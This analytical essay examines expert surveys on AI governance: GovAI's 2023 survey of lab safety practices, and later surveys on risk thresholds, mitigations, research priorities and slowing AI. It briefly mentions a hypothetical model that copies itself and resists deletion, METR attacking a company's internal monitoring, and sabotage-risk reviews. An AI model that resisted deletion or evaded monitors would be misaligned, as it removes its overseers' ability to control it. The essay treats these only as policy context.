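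On each of these four items, all but one of the 51 respondents agreed. One respondent was neutral about risk assessments, one answered "I don't know" on dangerous capabilities evaluations, one somewhat disagreed with audits, and one strongly disagreed with red teaming. These may have been four different people.

Agreement with the highest-rated practices was strong. Of the 51 respondents, 47 strongly agreed on risk assessments and 43 on audits. People who were going along with a respectable-sounding statement would probably have picked "somewhat agree" more often. Disagreement was concentrated, with seven of the 50 items receiving 41 of the 103 negative ratings.

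### What the wording leaves open

Fifty of 51 respondents agreed that AGI labs (the survey's term for AGI companies) "should establish appropriate safety restrictions for powerful models after deployment". The item lists examples, such as limits on who can use a model and on its internet access, but "appropriate" leaves the choice open. Someone who wants an identity check for every user and someone who wants a paragraph in the terms of service can both strongly agree. Likewise, 37 of the 38 people who answered the item on espionage wanted companies to take "adequate measures".

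The item on pausing, "AGI labs should pause the development process if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected," is nearly circular. It presumably means that companies should pause when a model is dangerous enough to justify pausing. One expert might have in mind a model that gives a chemistry student useful advice on nerve agents, and another a model that can copy itself to other computers and resist deletion. Both could be among the 47 who agreed (92.2%). The item also omits who decides, how long the pause lasts and what happens if competitors carry on.

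These qualifiers make the answers hard to interpret, but items can reach near-unanimity without them. The items on audits and red teaming contain nothing like "appropriate" and still reached 98% agreement. Including a qualifier doesn't guarantee near-unanimity either. The item on containment, which suggests measures such as keeping a model on computers with no network connection, also contains "sufficiently dangerous", and agreement was only 80.4%.

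The items on audits and red teaming both apply to "powerful models", a term the survey did not define. This may have affected agreement, since an expert who saw no point in auditing the models of 2023 could still agree by taking the term to mean later ones. The items also have no dates. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that some respondents may have taken "should" to mean now or within two years, and others in three to five years or as AGI approaches.

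The items are also about what companies should do, so a respondent could agree with all 50 while opposing any law that made them compulsory. Schuett and colleagues do envision a path to legislation, though, in which companies experiment, best practices emerge, standards bodies adopt them, and legislators write the standards into law. The survey addresses only the early part of that path.

One item has softer wording than the rest. It says that labs "should strongly consider" deploying powerful models only through an application programming interface (API), which lets outsiders send requests to a model without getting a copy of it. A company could arguably comply just by discussing the option. Even so, only 39 of 51 respondents agreed (76.5%), well below the average for all items. Schuett and colleagues regret the phrase and think agreement might have been even lower with a plain "should".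 The item is probably demanding because of the word "only", which rules out letting people download the model.

### Why the least popular items did badly

The items with the least support mostly involve telling or showing outsiders something before a release. The table lists them beside some popular items with similar content.

| What AGI labs should do | Agree | Disagree | Don't know | Answers |
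| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commission third-party audits before deploying powerful models | 98.0% | 2.0% | 0% | 51 |
| Report accidents and near misses to state actors and other labs | 96.1% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 51 |
| Share information about security threats and incidents with each other | 92.1% | 0% | 2.6% | 38 |
| Notify appropriate state actors before deploying powerful models | 72.5% | 9.8% | 5.9% | 51 |
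| Let researchers from other labs scrutinise powerful models before deployment | 59.0% | 15.4% | 17.9% | 39 |
| Not deploy models much more capable than any existing ones | 56.8% | 16.2% | 10.8% | 37 |
| Notify parties whom a powerful model will harm before deploying it | 55.6% | 5.6% | 22.2% | 36 |
| Notify other labs before deploying powerful models | 42.1% | 13.2% | 15.8% | 38 |

The first and last rows each name one action to take "before deploying powerful models", without a threshold, deadline or consequence. Agreement still differs by 56 points, so specificity can't explain the gap. Effort can't explain it either, since a company can notify its competitors with an email, while an audit takes far more work.

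Respondents more likely saw little use in telling competitors about a release in advance, or expected that doing so would cause problems. At the workshop GovAI held during the survey, participants mentioned antitrust law as an obstacle to practices that require companies to cooperate. But respondents did not object to cooperation between companies in general. Nobody disagreed with sharing security information, and 49 of 51 wanted companies to report accidents to one another. Schuett and colleagues suggest that some respondents may have considered advance notice infeasible. They point out that OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude came out on the same day, which they think was unlikely to be a coincidence.

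Company employees gave the item on capability jumps a mean score of 0.9 (on the scale from -2 to 2), against 0.4 for everyone else. This item is a better candidate for the explanation that experts back away from demanding proposals, because taken literally it forbids the kind of release that AI companies compete to make. But if demands on companies put people off, company employees should have liked it least. They also gave a higher score to letting other labs scrutinise models, at 1.2, against 0.3 among academics and 0.2 in civil society.

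On other items, company employees were the more reluctant group. They rated notifying a state actor 0.5, compared with 1.5 among academics, and the pause 1.4, compared with 1.9 among other respondents. None of these differences is statistically significant, and the academic and civil-society groups had only about a dozen members each. The differences are weak evidence for any explanation, though they suggest that a general dislike of strict rules does not explain all the lowest ratings.

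Some of the low scores also reflect puzzlement more than opposition. Only 2 of 36 respondents disagreed with notifying the people whom a model will harm, but 8 didn't know and 6 were neutral. It is unclear whom a company would notify about a general-purpose chatbot.

### Whether abstraction raised the agreement

Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract framing of the items contributed to the high agreement, and that more precise items would have received less. They give nearly the opposite explanation for the deployment results. Respondents strongly supported safety restrictions (a mean of 1.8) but gave less support to releasing models in stages (1.3), limiting them to an API (1.2) and not open-sourcing powerful models without evidence that it is safe (1.3). Schuett and colleagues suspect that these statements were "too general", because the right way to deploy a model depends on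 the circumstances.

These claims can be reconciled. A statement may gain support when it leaves the method open, as "appropriate safety restrictions" does. A statement that applies to every case loses the support of people who can think of exceptions. The item on staged release both names a method and applies it to all powerful models.

But a simpler reading is that the deployment items scored lower because they were *more* specific than the item on restrictions, and the answers fit that reading equally well. Generality is a weak explanation if it can account for both high and low scores after the fact.

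Several items also do not fit the abstraction explanation well. The bug bounty item describes a specific scheme, in which companies recognise and pay people who report unknown vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities, yet 48 of 51 respondents (94.1%) agreed with it, probably because bug bounties require little of a company. The internal audit item is among the most detailed in the survey, requiring a team that is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board of directors. Agreement with it was 86.3%, about the average for all items.

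The low agreement on the detailed enterprise risk management item reflected more uncertainty than opposition. The item names two frameworks as examples, the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and ISO 31000. Of 51 respondents, 29 agreed (56.9%), 3 disagreed, and 13 (25.5%) answered "I don't know". Schuett and colleagues think many respondents didn't know what enterprise risk management was, had not heard of the frameworks either, and needed a plainer description. The item on security standards, which also names two standards, had a "don't know" rate of 13.7%. Excluding the "don't know" answers, agreement rises to 76% for risk management and 91% for security standards.

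Here the detail may have turned agreement into uncertainty without creating much opposition. This differs from a case where an expert supports audits, then opposes them after learning that a regulator could use them to block a release. An example such as "ISO 31000" makes a proposal more specific only for people who know what that standard contains.

GovAI didn't ask about any practice in both a general and a detailed version, so the survey can't be used to determine how much the abstract framing mattered. The closest substitutes are pairs of overlapping items. Fifty of 51 respondents agreed that companies should take extensive measures to assess a powerful model's risks before deploying it. Only 41 agreed that companies should treat a significant update like a new model and, in particular, repeat the assessment. At least nine people therefore supported the assessment in general but didn't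 support repeating it after a significant update. Of the 36 people who answered the item on models that a company uses only internally, for example to write code, 28 (77.8%) wanted them treated the same as external releases.

Two items on information security form another such pair. 97.4% of respondents agreed that companies should take "adequate measures" against espionage, while 88.2% (45 of 51) agreed with the "military-grade information security" item, which says a company's protection should eventually match or exceed that of an intelligence agency. In both pairs, agreement was lower for the more detailed item, as the abstraction explanation predicts. But that item would also require more of the company, which could account for the entire drop. The drop was also fairly small.

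Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a survey proposes, could also have raised the scores. All 50 items recommend a safety or governance practice, so agreement was always the pro-safety answer, and respondents who would have agreed with anything can't be identified from the data. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, or about 13 seconds per item for someone who answered all 50, which left little time to think about thresholds or costs. But habitual agreement would have raised scores across the whole list, so it can't explain why the same people were nearly unanimous about audits and divided about notifying other labs.

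### The defence and the Unjournal's criticisms

Schuett and colleagues call the high agreement "a feature, not a bug". They intended the survey as a foundation that shows which practices have broad support. Others can then make those practices concrete and turn them into standards or rules, which would be too much for a single survey. In *New Survey*, their summary for GovAI's website, they also leave the details to future work.

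It makes sense to establish agreement on general practices before working out the details. If half of the experts had rejected audits in principle, there would have been little point in drafting rules for auditors, and the survey did identify a few ideas, such as notifying other labs, that had little support even in outline. But general agreement is a useful foundation only if some of it remains once the details are drafted. The survey provides no evidence on that, and experts who all support "audits" could still reject each other's versions.

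Two reviewers assessed the paper for The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research. Both rated it highly, according to *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Pacchiardi and Reinstein, 2025), which also discloses a minor conflict of interest in the second evaluation. The first reviewer objected that the items mostly capture agreement in principle and don't make respondents face the trade-offs of real governance. The reviewer asked whether respondents would still support red teaming or third-party audits if these significantly delayed product releases. No item mentions a delay, so the survey doesn't show whether they would.

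The second reviewer pointed out that GovAI took some of the statements from practices that AI companies already followed or planned, and then surveyed a sample that included many employees of those companies. These employees may have been endorsing their own companies' practices. The results are compatible with this, since company employees, who were 25 of the 51 respondents, had a higher mean score across all items (1.54) than academics (1.16) or people from civil society (1.36). But the means for academics and civil society were also above "somewhat agree", so removing the employees would weaken the consensus without eliminating it.

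Schuett and colleagues conclude that AGI labs need to improve their risk management. In its evaluation, the Unjournal found it difficult to see how this follows from the results, which seems only partly fair. The survey alone doesn't support the conclusion, because it asked what companies should do, not what they were doing. But the paper also compares the answers with public information, and the conclusion depends on that comparison being right. According to that information, no AGI lab seemed to have a board risk committee, a chief risk officer or an internal audit team.

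The closest thing to a reply to the evaluation is in the survey paper, published two years earlier. Schuett and colleagues write that they worded the items abstractly on purpose, that respondents might have answered differently if the items had named precise mechanisms, and that they did not ask respondents for their reasons. They want readers to treat the answers as views on the general idea of each practice, which leave the "why", "how" and "when" open.

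That is a fair description of the data, but other parts of the paper go further. Neither the abstract nor the list of key findings mentions that the practices were framed in abstract terms, and the paper says in its policy discussion that people who draft regulations could use the findings to decide "what specific provisions to include". The second reviewer therefore seems right to ask for more of these caveats in the stated results. A legislator who reads only the first page will see 98% support for third-party audits but won't learn that the experts may have had different audits in mind.

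### What companies and lawmakers made of the practices

AI companies have since specified details that GovAI left to others, at least for some practices. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compares the safety policies of 12 AI companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Eight of the policies contain conditions for halting a model's development, and these conditions differ considerably.

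Microsoft promised to pause if it identified a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate. Meta set a narrower condition, under which the model would have to uniquely enable a scenario that could end in catastrophe, with no way to mitigate the risk. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, tied a pause to its ability to secure the model. Magic, which develops AI for programming, would halt if its models passed certain coding benchmarks before its tests for dangerous capabilities were ready. NVIDIA's policy refers to "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", which is about as vague as the 2023 item. An expert who strongly agreed with that item might approve of all five policies or might see value in only one or two.

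Anthropic's policy at that time committed the company to pause training if a model became too capable for the security measures in place. The company dropped this pledge in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. One executive argued that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a first-person account by someone who had pushed for the change, adds that the old policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers didn't adhere to similar ones.

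The 2023 item does not mention competitors. Some of the 47 experts who agreed with it may have meant that a company should pause whatever its competitors do, and others that it should pause if they do too. This distinction hardly mattered to respondents in 2023, but it was central to Anthropic's decision three years later.

Third-party audits have also taken several forms. OpenAI's policy provides for independent evaluation of some models "when available and feasible", but the company's leadership makes the final decision on deployment. Before its 2026 rewrite, Anthropic's policy promised a roughly annual outside review of whether the company had followed its own procedures, not whether the outcomes were safe. In March 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by one of its models, and a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the company's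 internal monitoring systems. METR's *Featured Research* labels most of its model evaluations as partnerships with the developer. None of these arrangements would satisfy an expert who wanted auditors to have the power to stop a release.

The law on audits is milder than one might expect from the 98% agreement. In the passages that METR quotes, California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they approach using third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved in assessing a new model. A developer could presumably meet the second requirement by reporting that outsiders had little involvement.

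The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is closer to the item on pausing, since companies that sign it agree to proceed with a model only if its systemic risks are "acceptable". That word is vague in the same way as "sufficiently dangerous", but the code narrows its meaning by requiring signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

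The practice that California's law addresses most concretely, treating internal deployments like external ones, ranked 45th of the survey's 50 items by mean score. The law requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

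## Agreement on risk thresholds, specific safeguards and research priorities

GovAI's item on pausing did not specify how much danger is "sufficient", a cut-off that people who work on AI policy call a threshold. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts how to set one.

They define a threshold as a predefined point above which additional mitigations (measures that reduce a risk) are necessary. A *risk threshold* is based on the probability and severity of harm, for instance a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing a thousand people. A *capability threshold* is based on what a model can do and the safeguards that would be adequate for it. A *red line* marks a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. A *training compute threshold* is based on the amount of computation used to train the model. For example, the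 European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to identify general-purpose models with systemic risks.

Schuett and colleagues ran the survey from mid-September to mid-October 2024. They invited 379 people, 268 of them from an expert network of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, and 43.8% responded. Only about a fifth of the participants came from the private sector, a much smaller share than in the GovAI survey. Participants rated 98 statements on the same scale from -2 to 2. All questions were optional, so the number of people rating each statement fell from about 160 for the first statements to about 113 for the last.

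### From desirable qualities to actual settings

The survey never asked whether thresholds are a good way to govern AI, so there is no general agreement rate to compare with the answers on details. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the survey may have implied that thresholds are a good approach, and some participants questioned this in their comments. The closest substitutes are statements about the qualities a threshold should have, but someone who dislikes thresholds may still think that any threshold should at least be verifiable.

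The table gives the mean score for some of the statements. Neutral and "don't know" percentages appear only for the five statements with the highest rate of each. A dash means the rate was at most 21.7% for neutral answers or 8.7% for "don't know".

| Subject | Statement (shortened) | Mean | Neutral | Don't know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qualities | Outsiders can verify whether a system exceeds the threshold | 1.56 | – | – |
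| Qualities | Explicit arguments justify the threshold | 1.42 | – | – |
| Qualities | The threshold is a number or a range of numbers | 0.62 | 32.2% | – |
| Type | Some thresholds use capabilities and mitigations | 1.13 | – | – |
| Type | Some thresholds use risk estimates | 1.07 | – | – |
| Type | Some thresholds use training compute | 0.28 | – | – |
| How many | More than two tiers of risk thresholds | 0.50 | 25.4% | 8.7% |
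| How many | Two tiers of risk thresholds | 0.02 | 23.6% | 9.3% |
| How many | A single risk threshold for unacceptable risks | -0.67 | – | 9.9% |
| How many | At least two tiers of compute thresholds | 0.24 | 24.2% | 13.7% |
| How many | A single compute threshold | -0.53 | – | 12.4% |
| Who sets them | Panels of stakeholders | 1.08 | – | – |
| Who sets them | Governments and AI companies together | -0.03 | – | – |
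| Who sets them | AI companies alone | -1.43 | – | – |
| Consequence | Companies scrutinise a system further if it exceeds a risk threshold | 1.49 | – | – |
| Consequence | Exceeding a risk threshold should not be part of a strict decision rule | 0.00 | – | – |

Participants wanted risk thresholds to be justified, but they gave none of the possible justifications strong support. Expert opinion scored 0.63, standards from other dangerous industries 0.61, and cost-benefit analysis 0.59. The risks that people accept in everyday life, such as driving, scored -0.02. Participants may have mildly liked the first three methods, or they may have split into three groups that each favoured a different one.

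The experts were more united on capability thresholds. They agreed that threat models, which describe how a system could cause harm, should inform these thresholds (1.05). But they agreed just as much that the lack of accepted threat models makes the thresholds hard to set (1.06).

The survey asked whether there should be a threshold above which risk is unacceptable, and the mean response was 1.25. This statement is close to a definition, and none of the survey's 98 statements proposed a level for the threshold. Someone who would tolerate a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster can therefore agree with it as easily as someone who would tolerate one in a billion. When the statement specified a *single* threshold for unacceptable risks, the mean fell to -0.67. This is consistent with support for thresholds in general, because participants also wanted different thresholds for different types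 of harm (1.22), which conflicts with having a single one.

Respondents may also have read some of the high-scoring statements in different ways. Two of the five most popular statements were that thresholds should be "future-proof" (1.47) and "enforceable" (1.46). Schuett and colleagues warn that both words may have been ambiguous, even though the statements included explanations of them. "Future-proof" was meant to describe a threshold that is updated periodically, but it can also describe one that won't need updating.

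### Uncertainty about numbers, division about authority

The five highest "don't know" rates are all for statements about how many thresholds or tiers there should be. The true rates may be higher than the published ones. Each published rate corresponds to a whole number of people out of 161, but only 114 to 120 people answered these statements. If 161 is the denominator, the 13.7% who didn't know whether there should be at least two tiers of compute thresholds were 22 people, or about 19% of those who answered. If the same applies to the neutral answers, about half of those who answered took no position on that statement.

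Respondents agreed that risk thresholds should be set by panels that include academia, civil society and affected people (1.08), but not that governments and companies should share the job (-0.03). The survey's summary reports this more broadly, as general agreement that multiple stakeholders should set thresholds. The statement about sharing gave an example in which governments set outer bounds and companies set individual thresholds. The statement about panels was vaguer, because it didn't say how a panel would reach a decision or who would have the last word. It also included more groups, and either difference could explain its higher score.

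The mean for governments and companies sharing the job is near zero mostly because respondents disagreed with each other, not because they were indifferent. The statement is not among the five with the most neutral or "don't know" answers, so even with 161 as the denominator, more than half of those who answered must have taken a side.

The same reasoning applies to the strict decision rule, which had a mean of 0.00. Participants strongly agreed that a company should take a closer look at a system that exceeds a risk threshold, but were divided on whether exceeding it could automatically rule out deployment. Both statements name a consequence, so they are about equally specific, but the strict rule is far more demanding. Its wording is also awkward. Participants had to say whether they agreed that there should *not* be such a rule because risk estimates are unreliable, so an expert who distrusts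 the estimates but still wants a strict rule has no obvious answer.

The survey allows a cleaner comparison of triggers. Participants rated a duty to tell the government when a system crosses a red line (mean 1.26), exceeds a capability threshold (1.04) or exceeds a compute threshold (0.65). The participants, scale, date, action and amount of detail were the same in all three cases. Support was lowest for the compute threshold because participants had less faith in compute as a sign of danger.

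Acquiescence can't explain much of this pattern, because many statements conflicted with one another and participants were quite willing to reject some of them.

### Details that preserved or raised agreement

The statement with the most support overall was that outside actors should be able to verify whether a system exceeds a threshold (1.56). Support was only slightly lower when the statement specified accredited third parties (1.28), but it was 0.89 for state actors and 0.79 for companies assessing themselves.

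The statement about "unaccredited or accredited third-party auditors" scored only 0.46, much lower than the narrower statement limited to accredited auditors. Presumably, participants objected to unaccredited auditors, and specifying accreditation raised agreement by excluding them.

Agreement on using training compute was also higher when the statement was more specific. The general statement that some thresholds should use training compute scored 0.28 and had the widest spread of answers in the survey, while the statement that compute thresholds should identify systems that need further scrutiny scored 0.68. Some people who rejected the general statement may have been thinking of a rule under which compute alone decides whether a model is acceptable, which participants clearly opposed (a statement against it scored 1.20).

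Slightly fewer people responded to the second statement because some had dropped out, but this can't explain the rise. Even if all of them had strongly disagreed with the first statement, their departure would have raised the mean only to about 0.5.

The OECD got a similar result from an open question in a public consultation it ran alongside the survey. Of the 45 participants, 26 argued that compute thresholds should complement other types of threshold rather than stand alone. Three thought compute thresholds were sufficient, and four strongly opposed using them. The survey's ready-made statements therefore do not fully explain the agreement it found, although the consultation participants were volunteers and three people are known to have taken part in both.

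Private-sector participants also rated the same specific statement about compute lower than everyone else did, at -0.17 on average against 0.79. They were less supportive of telling an independent public body when a system exceeds a capability threshold (0.50 against 1.33). These gaps fit the idea that people support rules less when the rules would bind them, but the gaps may rest on very few people. All the averages that Schuett and colleagues give for the two groups are consistent with only 12 private-sector participants and 33 others, far fewer than the 166 who took part.

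### Safeguards rated against named harms

While the thresholds survey asked what companies and governments should do, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) asked whether particular safeguards would work. The researchers invited 303 experts and analysed complete answers from 76 (25%). Those 76 had expertise in fields including AI safety, biological weapons, elections and discrimination, and only 7.9% worked in industry.

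The experts rated 27 measures, each with a short description. In the description of audits, governments or independent third parties would assess a model's safety before its release, or contribute to the assessment. They would get access that lets them retrain the model for testing, "or further appropriate technical means". This description is more detailed than GovAI's one-line item, but it omits what happens to a model that fails.

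The experts said how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce four types of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. They had to assume that the law required the measure, companies carried it out well, and a competent regulator oversaw it. They could also answer "I don't know" or "not feasible".

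Uuk and colleagues single out eight measures, and for each they give the lowest and highest agreement rate across the four risks.

| Measure | Lowest | Highest | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety incident reports and sharing of security information | 70% | 91% | 21 |
| Risk assessments before deployment | 70% | 86% | 16 |
| Third-party audits before deployment | 62% | 87% | 25 |
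| Whistleblower protections | 66% | 75% | 9 |
| External assessment of a company's testing procedure | 63% | 83% | 20 |
| Risk-focused governance structures | 59% | 79% | 20 |
| Intolerable risk thresholds | 51% | 78% | 27 |
| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 51% | 84% | 33 |

The differences come from the same people rating the same measure for different harms. Many experts commented that filtering a model's inputs and outputs suits risks from biological weapons or cyberattacks, where harmful content is fairly easy to define, but doubted that it would do much about bias or threats to democracy. The experts answered for all four risks in one table, which may have encouraged them to distinguish between the risks.

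If a survey described filtering in the same way but asked only whether it would reduce "systemic risk", agreement could vary by at least 33 points depending on how experts interpreted the term. Based on these numbers, at least 84% would agree if each expert thought of the harm that filtering handles best, but at most 51% would if each agreed only when filtering worked against all four harms.

Whistleblower protections are the clearest case of experts still agreeing when questions were specific. For each of the four harms, between 66% and 75% of experts thought these protections would work.

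### What the ratings leave out

The figure for third-party audits was 98% in the GovAI results and between 62% and 87% in the 2024 panel. For risk assessments, it was 98% in the GovAI results and between 70% and 86% in the 2024 panel. Question specificity may not explain all of the difference. The 2024 panel was asked about named harms, but it was also broader, included few people from industry, and answered a year later.

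Most importantly, the question had changed from whether a company should do something to whether doing it would reduce a risk. Uuk and colleagues caution that experts who agree that a measure would reduce a risk may not support adopting it, since they may think it costs too much. Conversely, an expert can want audits on principle without expecting them to prevent discrimination.

The instructions had experts assume that measures would be implemented well, for example that an audit would be well run under a competent regulator. This removed much of what might have divided them. Several participants objected that the measures' effectiveness depended on large "ifs" of this kind. Uuk and colleagues accept that the survey may have overestimated the practical impact of some measures.

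According to the paper, at least 91% of experts considered each measure technically feasible. But the survey had no separate feasibility scale, only a "not feasible" option. The paper seems to count everyone who didn't choose that option as believing the measure was feasible, which would include people who answered "I don't know". The option also referred only to immature science or technology, so experts who thought that companies would never accept a measure, or that regulators couldn't enforce it, had no reason to choose "not feasible".

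Checking the identity of certain users was the least feasible measure by this count, at 9%, or about seven people. Unlearning, which removes dangerous knowledge from a trained model, was next at 8%. The 24 experts who commented on feasibility were more doubtful than these numbers suggest. Some thought, for example, that nobody can yet forecast a model's abilities well enough to assess its risks before training.

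Uuk and colleagues also asked the experts to choose the ten measures that would work best in combination. This forced them to set priorities, which a rating scale doesn't. Almost two-thirds chose third-party audits. Uuk and colleagues also stress that more than 40% chose each of the eight measures in the table, but that threshold is only slightly above the 37% that the average measure would get if every expert chose ten out of 27.

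### How a longer description can hide disagreement

In June 2024, before the main survey, Uuk and colleagues tested an earlier list of 37 measures on 15 people at an AI safety conference. Ethics reviews and dual control, which requires at least two people to approve critical decisions, were among the five lowest-rated measures.

The final list doesn't include ethics boards or "multi-party authorisation requirements" separately. It groups them with board risk committees, chief risk officers and internal audit teams under "risk-focused governance structures". For each risk, between 59% and 79% of the experts thought this package would reduce it. Although the description is detailed, an expert who believed in internal audits but thought ethics boards useless could still agree that the package would reduce a risk. The later experts may have liked ethics boards more than the 15 people in June,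 who were a different group, but we can't tell from their answers about the whole package.

The wording of another measure, "intolerable risk thresholds", became more specific in a useful way. The June version didn't say who would set the thresholds, and one participant commented that they would be effective if legitimate third parties set them. The final version assigns the task to a third party, such as a regulator or a standards body. The June version was the highest-rated of the 37 measures, and agreement with the final version ranged from 51% to 78%. The extra detail didn't necessarily lower support, because the June participants rated effectiveness over the next five years without separating the four harms.

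At least one description in the paper is probably wrong. The table of measures uses the same text for "sharing safety cases" and "transparent governance structures", describing both as telling a regulator how the company makes high-stakes decisions. But a safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. Experts commenting on safety cases worried about an exception for proprietary information, which the printed description doesn't mention, so they had presumably read a different text.

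### From safety research in general to 105 research areas

Large majorities of AI researchers agreed that AI safety research deserves a higher priority, both in a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues and in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Respondents could agree without specifying which research, how much money it should get or what should get less. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Expert Survey* that such surveys measure attitudes to AI safety as a whole and don't rank research topics. For their own survey, they divided the field into 105 areas and asked specialists to rate them.

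The survey asked respondents to rate only areas they knew. For importance, they rated from 1 to 5 whether solving an area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in damage. For tractability, they rated whether an additional $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

Of the 53 respondents, 52 (98%) rated at least one area 4 or higher on both scales, but as in the example of the three audits, they didn't all have the same thing in mind. Respondents chose their areas by expertise, so many were probably rating their own field.

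O'Brien and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about research into implementing safety mechanisms. Three of the ten areas with the most varied ratings concerned the security of hardware and infrastructure. The five areas with the least varied ratings all concerned evaluation, monitoring or detection.

This result would be important if it held up, because it suggests that specialists agree on looking for danger but disagree on what to do about it. However, the evidence is thin. The survey excluded 29 areas that too few people had rated, and many of the remaining areas had only three or four ratings. If four people rated an area 5, 5, 4 and 4, changing one 4 to a 2 would raise the standard deviation from 0.6 to 1.4 and move the area from consensus to dispute.

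High averages also leave little room for disagreement. The four ratings for the importance of evaluating deception and similar behaviour averaged 4.75, which is possible only with three 5s and a 4. An average of 4 could come from four 4s or from three 5s and a 1. Four of the five areas with the least varied ratings were among the 15 rated highest, so some of the consensus on them may just reflect how close their ratings were to the top of the scale.

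Adding a budget and a deadline made a large difference in some areas. Four people rated access control, which limits who can use or change an AI system, an average of 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. O'Brien and colleagues think such areas need larger and longer programmes. A low tractability rating could mean that an expert considers $10 million far too little or that they consider the work hopeless.

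The general claim and these ratings differ in much more than specificity. The 2019 and 2023 surveys questioned AI researchers in general, while O'Brien and colleagues, who collected their answers in the winter of 2024–25, mainly invited researchers who had written key papers in the areas on their list. About 10% of those invited replied. The earlier surveys asked about priority relative to the present, while the later one asked about severe harm and the effect of a fixed sum of money.

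Specialists still supported some specific research in their ratings. Sixteen people rated the detection of hidden or previously unmeasured capabilities, the most for any area, and their ratings averaged 4.38 for importance and 4.25 for tractability. Tools for monitoring AI agents averaged 4.67 and 4.22 from nine people. Better methods and metrics for evaluating AI systems averaged 4.14 and 4.20, with 14 or 15 ratings on each question and the second-smallest variation of any area.

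## Slowing, pausing or stopping AI development in surveys and signed statements

GovAI's item on pausing was about a company that finds dangerous capabilities in its own model. Other surveys covered how fast AI as a whole should advance. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% of respondents preferred slower progress. In the O'Donovan survey, from summer 2024, about 40% rejected developing AI as quickly as possible. In October 2026, more than half of the researchers in a small survey by the news site Cybernews wanted to slow or pause work on the most advanced systems.

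The figures come from three different questions, and the 40% doesn't measure support for a slowdown, so they don't show a steady rise in that support, although their order suggests one.

### Which speed would make researchers most optimistic

In the AI Impacts survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked respondents which "rate of global AI progress over the next five years" would make them feel most optimistic about humanity's future. They told respondents to "assume any change in speed affects all projects equally".

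| Answer | Share of respondents |
| --- | --- |
| Much faster | 15.6% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Much slower | 4.8% |

Slightly more people preferred faster progress (38.4%) than slower progress (34.7%). Either side could claim a majority by counting the people who chose the current speed as its own, since 61.6% did not choose faster progress and 65.3% did not choose slower progress.

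The instruction about all projects removes a common objection to slowing down, that competitors will carry on and take the lead. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes AI executives and researchers who increasingly believe they can't safely slow the race on their own. A researcher who would welcome a worldwide slowdown may oppose one that binds only her own company or country, so support for a one-sided slowdown was probably below 34.7%.

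Respondents also didn't have to say what anyone should do. Someone can feel more optimistic about a future with slower AI progress and still think that every available way to slow it, such as licences or limits on computing power, would do more harm than good.

Respondents who expect AI progress to accelerate but choose "current speed" belong with those who want a slowdown, relative to the course they expect. Most respondents thought that progress in their own area had sped up during their time in it. The median respondent also gave roughly even odds to the argument that AI systems doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years.

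In the same survey, 70% wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, while 35% preferred slower progress. Not everyone saw both questions, but if those who answered each one had similar views, at least 35% of researchers wanted more safety research without preferring slower progress.

### Why rejecting maximum speed is not support for a slowdown

O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers how strongly they agreed that "AI should be developed as quickly as possible". Four in ten disagreed and 29% agreed, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). The other three in ten or so presumably chose the neutral answer.

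The statement describes the fastest possible development, so people can reject it for very different reasons. Someone content with the present speed should disagree, and so should someone who wants faster progress but would accept a month of safety testing before each release.

The AI Impacts answers illustrate how much this could matter. Only 35% of respondents wanted progress to slow down, but 84% would reject the statement if only those who wanted "much faster" progress accepted it.

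The actual result was far below 84%. The share who agreed was almost twice the share who chose "much faster" in the AI Impacts survey. The two surveys reached different people, but some respondents probably also read the phrase loosely, as "without needless delay" or "as quickly as is safe". The 40% who disagreed may therefore include fewer people who like the current speed than a literal reading would predict. It is unknown how many of them wanted a slowdown, because the item didn't offer that option.

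Researchers who consider AGI inevitable were much more likely to agree with the statement. Perhaps they see little point in delaying something that will happen anyway, or want their own side to develop it first. They may also be more enthusiastic about AI, since Tech Brew reports that they were more likely to see more benefits than risks in it.

Speed was not a leading worry for many of those who disagreed. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers what one thing about AI worried them most, 1.6% of answers were about rapid development and 1.0% were about progress stalling.

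### How slowing and pausing add up to a majority

Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's Romanian news report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. All had published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning, including preprints. The question about speed concerned frontier AI, the most advanced models under development.

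Playtech reports that 39.2% wanted to slow development, 15.7% wanted a temporary pause, and 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace. Playtech doesn't break down the other 19.6%, which may include people who wanted faster development and people who didn't know. The percentages fit 102 answers, which would mean one participant skipped the question.

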